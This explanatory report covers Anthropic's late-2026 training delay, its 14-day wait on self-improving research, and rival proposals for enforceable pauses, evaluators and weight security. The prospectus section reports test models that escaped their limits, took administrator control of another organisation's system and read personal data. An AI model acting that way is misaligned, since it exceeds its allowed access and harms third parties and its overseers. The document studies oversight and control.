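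Anthropic is delaying training because of how quickly AI now helps to develop AI. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October. It estimated the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought about 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

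Amodei described the wait as a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement. It should give researchers time to learn how a new model behaves before the company uses it to build the next one. Anthropic needed more time in February, when its 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview missed the behaviour that later worried the company most.

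The 14-day wait will set research back by much less than 14 days, because staff can keep using the previous model. If a new model makes research g times as fast as its predecessor, a wait of w days sets research back by w(1 − 1/g) days. The table applies this formula to Anthropic's trial and to the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

| Length of wait | New model makes research 20% faster | New model doubles research speed |
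|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 days lost | 7 days lost |
| 60 days | 10 days lost | 30 days lost |
| 90 days | 15 days lost | 45 days lost |

The formula assumes that, without the wait, the new model would be available for research for that entire period. In practice, staff would need time to test it and learn to use it, so the real loss would be smaller still. For now, the trial is more useful for testing than for slowing progress. It would slow progress more if each new model improved research by a larger factor.

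Enforcement depends on separating capabilities research from safety research, which is often difficult. Teaching a model not to cheat on coding tasks, for example, makes it both safer and a better programmer. Anthropic decides how to classify each project. Amodei suggested that an outside evaluator could judge such cases, but Tech Trenches points out that the essay doesn't say whether anyone will check the 14 days, or record and publish which jobs used the model.

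Evaluators working inside the company could fill this gap, and Anthropic had already begun to let some in. But thezvi wrote on 2 December that developers were not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Stronger weight security could add to this problem, since every evaluator with access to a restricted cluster is another person a spy might recruit.

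### What Anthropic told investors in October

Anthropic had disclosed the delay five weeks before Amodei's essay. On 26 October it filed the prospectus for its initial public offering. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the 335-page document covers theft by states and by the company's own employees. In it, Anthropic describes how someone might get a job there under a false identity or pressure an employee to hand over data. The company also warns that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

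Anthropic disclosed the delay in the same section on risks. According to Tech Trenches, the company wrote in the filing that it had "recently" decided to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to strengthen its protection against theft. It also warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue.

| | Prospectus, 26 October | Essay, 30 November |
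|---|---|---|
| Length of the delay | More than a month | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Reason | To protect weights and intellectual property from theft | To protect weights and improve alignment |
| Presented as | A risk to growth and competitiveness | A voluntary step towards a higher standard of safety |
| AI that improves AI | Essential to the business, on thezvi's reading | Dangerous without human oversight; Anthropic tries a 14-day wait |

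The two accounts probably describe the same delay. Both concern the next major model, and a run moved from November to January is delayed by more than a month, for which "at least six weeks" is a more exact figure. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported that Anthropic had "paused training" for more than a month, which could suggest that a run had already started and stopped, but its own account of the filing refers to a delay in pretraining. If the company had already waited a month by October and then waited again, the total delay would be longer than Amodei claimed, and he would have had little reason to leave that out.

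The difference in the reasons given for the delay is more important. Reports of the prospectus mention only theft, while the essay also mentions alignment. Anthropic may have added alignment as a purpose of the delay in November, or it may have left it out of the filing because investors would more easily understand theft as a business risk. Either way, the prospectus suggests that weight security was an important reason for the delay from the start.

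The prospectus also reported that four models had reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An early version of one model found a stored password, took administrator control of another organisation's system and read someone's personal data. Anthropic responded by suspending some tests and pausing its riskier reinforcement learning environments. These incidents are compatible with Amodei's claim that no incident prompted the training delay, because they involved models escaping their limits rather than thieves taking weights.

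Anthropic presented itself as less willing to slow down in its filing than in the essay. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi read the filing as saying that the company would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would pace its development only if the whole industry did. He described the core of its business plan as using AI to build better AI, and reported its warning that it would lose to rivals if it failed at this. In his view, Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

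That reading fits the different audiences. Investors want to know what might reduce the value of their shares, and a company that promises them open-ended delays will find it harder to raise money. But Anthropic disclosed in the filing that such delays could happen, and that its directors must weigh shareholders' interests against the company's public-benefit purpose and the interests of other people affected. Anthropic had promised in its 2024 policy to prepare its internal stakeholders for a pause, and it used the prospectus to do something similar for the public investors who were about to become its owners.

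### Criticisms of the delay, and possible replies

The most basic objection is that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay. Tech Trenches argues that no outsider saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Training runs can also slip for ordinary reasons, such as late chips or unfinished data, and a company could describe such a slip as a safety measure.

The prospectus partly answers the objection. False statements in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did move something. Anthropic also disclosed the delay as a cost before it had an essay to promote, which makes it unlikely that the company invented the delay for publicity. But the filing as reported does not give the original start date. Next time, Anthropic could answer the objection by giving its planned schedule to an outside evaluator in advance.

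Critics also note that smaller research projects continued. Small experiments don't produce the weights of the next large model, so they don't undermine the delay's security purpose, but they do reduce how far it sets Anthropic back. In 2024, the company estimated that better algorithms make training 2.8 times more efficient each year. At that rate, six more weeks of research would make a run about 13% more efficient. A run that would have taken 90 days could produce the same model in 80, recovering about ten of the 42 days lost. Anthropic might recover more now that AI is speeding up research.

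A third complaint is that Anthropic itself judges whether it has met the safety and security standards it requires before training the next generation of models, which Amodei said it had raised. The promise to extend the delay therefore depends on the company's own judgement, and it will be under pressure in January from its new shareholders and from competitors. Its next Risk Report is due by mid-February under its own policy. If the report clearly explained what had changed since August and which attackers the weights could now withstand, outsiders would have something to check.

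thezvi raises a similar doubt about Amodei's broader promise. In the essay, Amodei wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", meaning if Anthropic stopped believing that it could build AI safely. thezvi found no explanation of why Amodei holds that belief, or how the company would discover that it was wrong. The training delay is easier to judge than this promise, because Anthropic has at least named a month by which it must decide whether to continue.

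The delay may also have cost Anthropic little. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, so customers had recent models to buy while pretraining waited. thezvi put its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If, for illustration, the next model would raise revenue by a tenth, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $0.8 billion. He also reported that the company had $131 billion on hand, so it could afford such a loss.

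Amodei anticipated the objection that six weeks is short, arguing that the delay is substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lost lead time is a better measure of the sacrifice than lost revenue. The delay would use up half of a three-month lead, and a developer that loses the lead may also lose customers and influence.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay came out and closed at $106.45, against an offering price of $83 eleven days earlier. But the company was also about to join a group of widely followed stock indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy its shares, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise came from investors' view of the delay.

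Tech Trenches also questions the timing, because Anthropic's warnings about AI have often come close to product launches or fundraising. The article admits it cannot prove that anyone planned this. Anthropic launches products and raises money so often that some of its warnings would fall near those events by chance. The company also told investors about the delay more than three weeks before trading began, rather than hiding it until after the share sale, which weakens the argument.

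Anthropic did not make the delay conditional on other developers doing the same, and for them this is its most important feature. Tech Trenches contrasts this with a pledge from June, which applied only if every rival also slowed down. By delaying on its own, Anthropic showed that its February argument against stopping alone doesn't rule out every unilateral step, although six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than the years it thought full protection against states might take.

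On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement signed by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Given the timing, it was probably not a response to Anthropic's delay. OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than lose control of it, and asked other leading developers to make the same commitment. According to Tech Trenches, the statement contains no numerical threshold, timeline or means of enforcement, so a developer could not use it to decide when to hold back a training run.

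## Proposals to bind every developer to the same rule

In the essay that announced Anthropic's training delay, Amodei also proposed a law that would let regulators stop a developer from training a model whose security had not kept up with its abilities. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that the leading developers agree on shared limits. Both ideas would put rivals under the same restrictions at the same time, which no company can do with a promise of its own.

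### Why a company's own promise is hard to believe

A company gives up nothing by promising to pause until one of its models turns out to be dangerous. By then rivals are often close behind, so the company has most to lose from stopping just when it is supposed to stop. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* covers a statement that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed in July 2026. They wrote that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman made a related complaint that the company was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers worked to comparable standards.

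The company also judges whether it has met its own trigger. For example, Anthropic's AI research threshold depends partly on whether the pace of AI progress has doubled. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put Anthropic's recent progress at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the company could be on either side of the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote on 5 November that the company would publish its own view in the coming weeks. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply only past this threshold, so it has a commercial interest in whether it has crossed it.

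Finally, a company can rewrite its promise, as Anthropic did in February when it withdrew its general commitment to pause. Some freedom to revise is useful because nobody yet knows where the thresholds should be. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) compares early commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases, tests and improves. That is a sensible way to develop a good rule, but rivals can't rely on a rule that may soon change.

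### What would make a pause believable

A promise to pause is more credible if outsiders can tell when the pause should begin. The easiest triggers to observe, such as the amount of computing used in training, are poor measures of what a model can do. Triggers tied more closely to the danger are harder to test. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) suggests pairing each trigger with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in principle. For a weapons trigger, testers might check whether a model can guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as building the weapon. Developers could then design tests that are easier to run, using the limit eval as a guide.

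Somebody outside the company also needs to be able to check that it is following the rule. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, compares AI with nuclear testing. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It didn't cover underground tests, which they couldn't. A data centre training a dangerous model looks much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions, so a checker needs access to the company's systems and records.

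The penalty for a breach, multiplied by the chance of being caught, must also exceed what a company gains from breaking the rule. If the gain is $800 million and a weak checker would catch only one breach in five, the penalty has to exceed $4 billion.

The last requirement is a known condition for resuming. Without one, a company might face the endless halt that Anthropic feared under its old policy, or it might restart whenever it chose. A fixed period is the easiest condition to check, but it can run out before security has improved.

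The table compares the main proposals on these four points, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Trigger | Checker | Penalty for breach | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles, 30 November | Capability thresholds, not yet set | Government agencies or licensed outsiders; evaluators inside companies | Regulators can block training or use | Matching safeguards, not yet defined |
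| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Imminent danger of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A judge can suspend the model | None reported |
| OpenAI's shared limits, 22 and 30 November | A score for predicting text, plus other tests; no limit set | None named | None named | Better ways to monitor models, not yet defined |
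| White House Accord, 29 September | None reported | Independent evaluators | None in law | None reported |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Risk levels that each developer sets | The European Commission, plus outside reviewers | Fines | The developer judges the risk acceptable |

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's essay is an outline of about 4,000 words, not a bill. Its principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and "pacing the frontier". Pacing the frontier bears most directly on weight security. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), regulators could block the training or use of a model if its capabilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safety and security. Anthropic's 2023 policy contained a similar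 rule, but only Anthropic could enforce it.

The November principles would give regulators power over training, which goes further than what Amodei had asked for in June. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. The government could block or reverse a model's release, and companies would have to meet strong security standards for their weights. But blocking a release does not prevent theft of the weights. Under the principles, regulators could act before the weights exist, and the required risk assessments would cover training and internal use as well as release.

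The June proposals were more specific about security. Anthropic's companion document, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require developers to protect their whole development environment against outsiders and insiders and to test their defences regularly. They would also have to describe their security publicly in general terms and give details to a government agency on request. The agency could presumably have read the caveats about six security controls that Anthropic blacked out in its August Risk Report.

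Amodei has not yet defined which protections match which capabilities. RAND's five security levels are the obvious starting point, but a regulator would first have to turn them into pass-or-fail requirements. Until then, a company whose training run had been blocked wouldn't know what it had to do to resume. The proposed 60- to 90-day wait before a new model helps build its successor would not protect the weights. It has a clearer end, although Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that a qualified agency could extend it.

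thezvi doubted that the requirement for risk assessments would have much force. He couldn't see how to specify a report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game if they chose to. He also pointed out that Anthropic had written one safety document to comply with California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI transparency, and kept its own policy separately. A power to block training is less open to this problem if the testers are independent and can look beyond the company's report.

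Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they comply with the new rules. Someone harmed by a stolen model might then be able to sue the developer that guarded it badly. The threat of lawsuits could encourage better security, but a court would act only after the harm was done, and victims would have to trace it to one developer's weights.

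### Anthropic's draft bill and the alternatives in Congress

Six weeks before the essay, Anthropic was offering Congress a narrower bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft that Politico obtained in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of the harm shown in the table, and only if that risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, which would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington for a suspension.

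Poor weight security would rarely meet that test. It does no harm until someone steals the model and uses it, and government lawyers would have to show that both steps were foreseeable and the harm imminent, perhaps with no sign of an intruder. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that developers would have to maintain "a robust security programme". Published accounts don't describe what would happen to a developer whose programme fell short.

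Developers could pay their own evaluators, provided the fee didn't depend on the result. Companies pay financial auditors in a similar way, and in both cases the wish to be hired again is a reason to be lenient. Registration with the Commerce Department would help only if the department were willing to deregister lenient evaluators.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) criticised the bill's high threshold and its concentration of power in a single department. The bill would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. The government can already restrict access through export controls, a rougher tool. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, export controls forced Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12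 June. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day. Under the draft bill, a suspension would have to go through a judge, although it is unclear from reports whether that would rule out using export controls again.

The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Amodei wrote that in most areas federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further. The two positions are compatible only if federal law overrides state law in only a few areas.

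Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted another bill on catastrophic risks. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for people to control. That limit would be permanent, so unlike a pause it would need no condition for resuming, but someone would still have to define it.

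An older bill does better on three of the four points. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal from late 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It would have the Department of Energy test any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and fine developers for each day they failed to comply. The department could not change which models are covered without Congress, so the rule would be hard to weaken quietly. But the bill would require developers to take part in testing, not to secure their weights. They would also have to hand over weights on request, which could create another copy for a spy to steal.

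Any of these bills would need to get past President Trump, who opposes broad restrictions on AI development. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Democrats made sweeping gains in the November midterm elections, so the next Congress may press harder for safety rules.

### Limits that developers would agree among themselves

Pachocki's trigger is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Testers give the model text it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that came next. The log-perplexity is the average of the logarithms of those probabilities, with the sign reversed: L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ for N tokens. A perfect predictor would score zero. The table converts OpenAI's scores to the typical probability, e^(−L), which is easier to interpret, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.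 The scores and abilities come from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
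| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | More new abilities, but OpenAI doesn't know which |

Pachocki proposed that developers commit not to pass certain scores until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the tools that read a model's written reasoning. One advantage for weight security is that developers can measure how well a model predicts during pretraining, so a company could see a limit approaching and stop before the dangerous weights were finished.

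However, perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. thezvi noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being released almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from training after pretraining and from reasoning. Under a perplexity limit alone, a developer could pause pretraining and keep making its existing model more dangerous through reinforcement learning. Pachocki acknowledged this gap and wanted to combine perplexity with other measurements. A METR employee who goes by Tenobrus, speaking personally, thought perplexity was still a better guide than the amount of computing, because much recent progress comes from using computing more efficiently.

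Outsiders can't yet use the score as a trigger either. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) explains that OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which others don't have. Developers also test on different data, and Microsoft's AI chief objected that their scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Nobody knows the lowest possible score. Pachocki warned, in remarks that Mint's *Explained* reproduces, that as models approach it, each small improvement will correspond to a larger jump in ability. Evenly spaced limits would therefore become too far apart.

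Altman and Brockman adopted the idea on 30 November. They wanted the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Monitoring matters more for a model that misbehaves than for one that a spy copies. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's plan would leave the decision to developers, whereas Amodei's would leave it to the law. OpenAI gave governments no specific role and named nobody to check compliance. Altman called the plan a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

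Rivals that agree to hold back their products may also break competition law. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. A shared limit might therefore need legislation even if every developer wanted it.

### The White House Accord and the European rules

Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* describes it as based on industry self-regulation, with four layers of oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The companies also agreed to independent evaluations. Amodei welcomed such initiatives but thought that a single company breaking its word would be enough to put the public at risk. The published accounts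 mention no event that would oblige a company to stop, so it would be hard to show that a company had broken the accord by continuing.

The European Union's AI Act is the only measure in the first table with legal force. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out one way for developers to comply with the Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers commit to setting a security goal that names the attackers they mean to stop, including insiders and outside attackers who don't work for states. They must keep track of every device and location that holds copies of the weights, encrypt the copies, and have independent reviewers test their defences. A record of where copies were stored would have helped OpenAI in July, when it found a forgotten checkpoint days after it had tried to shut down a dangerous family of models.

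Signatories to the code also undertake to continue developing or selling a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, which is close to a promise to pause. But each developer sets its own risk levels and makes that judgement itself, as in the companies' own policies. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, although the Act still applies to the company. The code is aimed at models that companies put on the European market, so it is doubtful whether it covers a model such as Anthropic's Model 2, which only the company's staff have used.

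The European Commission can demand information, evaluate models and, since August 2026, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's annual revenue were four times its third-quarter figure of $16.8 billion, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. If its next model would raise revenue by a tenth, skipping a six-week delay would gain the company about $0.8 billion. The fine would deter it from doing so if it thought the chance of being caught and fined the full amount was above roughly 40%. Skipping a one-year delay would gain about $6.7 billion, so even a guaranteed $2 billion fine would not be a deterrent.

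The chance of being caught may be low. Developers must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites two incidents from 2026 that suggest gaps in reporting. OpenAI did not report the first, which involved RubyGems, and has not said whether it reported the second, a breach of an Australian government health portal. Uncertainty about which incidents must be reported may partly explain these gaps.

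### What evaluators inside a company can check

In September, Amodei called embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders with lasting access similar to an employee's, the key to verifying any commitment on the pace of AI development. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company followed the practices it claimed.

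The nearest published example of such access is METR's investigation of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, although McCandlish stressed that it was separate from the embedded-evaluator programme. METR's access included data on training and computing, and results from unreleased models. The Indian Express' report of 5 November, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, lists three unreleased models. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. The company has to protect the valuable weights of each model, and outsiders could learn of such models only from the company or from someone with access.

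METR measured how quickly Anthropic's research was speeding up. Accounts of its report don't mention any examination of weight security or the training delay, so the report is not evidence that the weights are safe or that the delay is real.

Much depends on who controls publication. Because Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence, METR accepted that readers had to trust its judgement more than was ideal. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

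The terms for embedded evaluators are better. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic gave up the right to block their publications and can ask for removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say what kind of material it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified. SecureBio, a biosafety group, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

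With this access, the six researchers could probably verify a pause by looking for signs of a training run that began before January or by asking the pretraining staff. They might also be able to check the 14-day wait if Anthropic records which jobs use a new model. Judging whether security is good enough to resume is much harder. It requires attempting the attacks that the system should withstand, and for SL4 or SL5 that takes people who know how states break into networks, whereas METR specialises in testing AI models. Embedded evaluators can therefore help much more at the start of a security pause than with the decision to end it, unless security specialists join them.

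In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argued that six people can't audit a leading AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He had seen small security audit teams find real problems in the parts they reached and miss the rest. Checking one date would be more manageable for a team that size.

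### Objections to a common rule

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the weak point of Amodei's plan. He argued that Amodei wrote at length about making AI behave well but said nothing about the officials who could switch it off. A government could use such a power to punish a company it disliked or to favour a friendly one. Amodei's June essay partly addressed this by limiting the power to four named risks and calling for protection against political favouritism. The judge in Anthropic's draft bill serves the same purpose. But each limit also makes it harder to act against a company whose only fault is poor security. It might work better to let a regulator block a training run only if the developer had failed a published security test, and to let the run start as soon as the developer passed.

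Le Pogam also thinks that rules for companies with large legal teams would let the largest ones write the regulations and shut out newcomers. The economist George Stigler argued more generally in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually end up controlling the rules meant to restrain them. Anthropic's answer is to exempt smaller firms. Its June framework covered only makers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute that revenue-based exemptions spare them the cost of compliance.

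The exemption creates a problem for weight security, because a thief would choose the least protected of several similar models. If training methods keep improving 2.8-fold a year, as Anthropic estimated in 2024, a smaller firm could match today's model two years later with about an eighth of the computing. A fixed computing threshold would then miss an equally dangerous model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) gave the speed of progress as one reason to regulate the largest companies as companies, as the law does with banks and insurers. That would cover all of a large developer's models, including unreleased ones, but would still leave out the small firm. Security duties based on a model's capabilities would cover both, but testing would be harder.

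Developers in other countries might continue anyway. Trump has cited China's progress to argue for lighter rules, and he rejected the September call to slow down. Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On that estimate, a six-week block would use up between 12% and 23% of the lead, and a block lasting until the weights were safe from the most capable states could easily use up all of it. To protect the lead, Amodei wants the United States to stop exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off remote access to data centres. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's *Global Times* condemned Amodei's September proposals as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

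The New Indian Express draws on a model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its cases, the leader pauses and the follower speeds up to take advantage. The follower stops doing this when it comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, but a shortage of chips does not have the same effect. If that is right, export controls alone won't make a common rule safe for the countries that adopt it. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that governments speed up work on verification technology so that countries that distrust each other could check an agreement. It also recommends that any rule avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.

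A rule about weight security comes closer to meeting that condition than a general slowdown does. A Chinese developer that ignored it would gain some time, but if American companies used the pause to secure their weights, their rivals would find it harder to catch up by stealing a model. European law can also reach foreign developers that want customers in Europe, though not a state programme that sells nothing there. But a rule that kept an American developer from training until its weights were secure would protect very little if a foreign developer published the weights of an equally capable model, and Chinese companies often publish the weights of their models.
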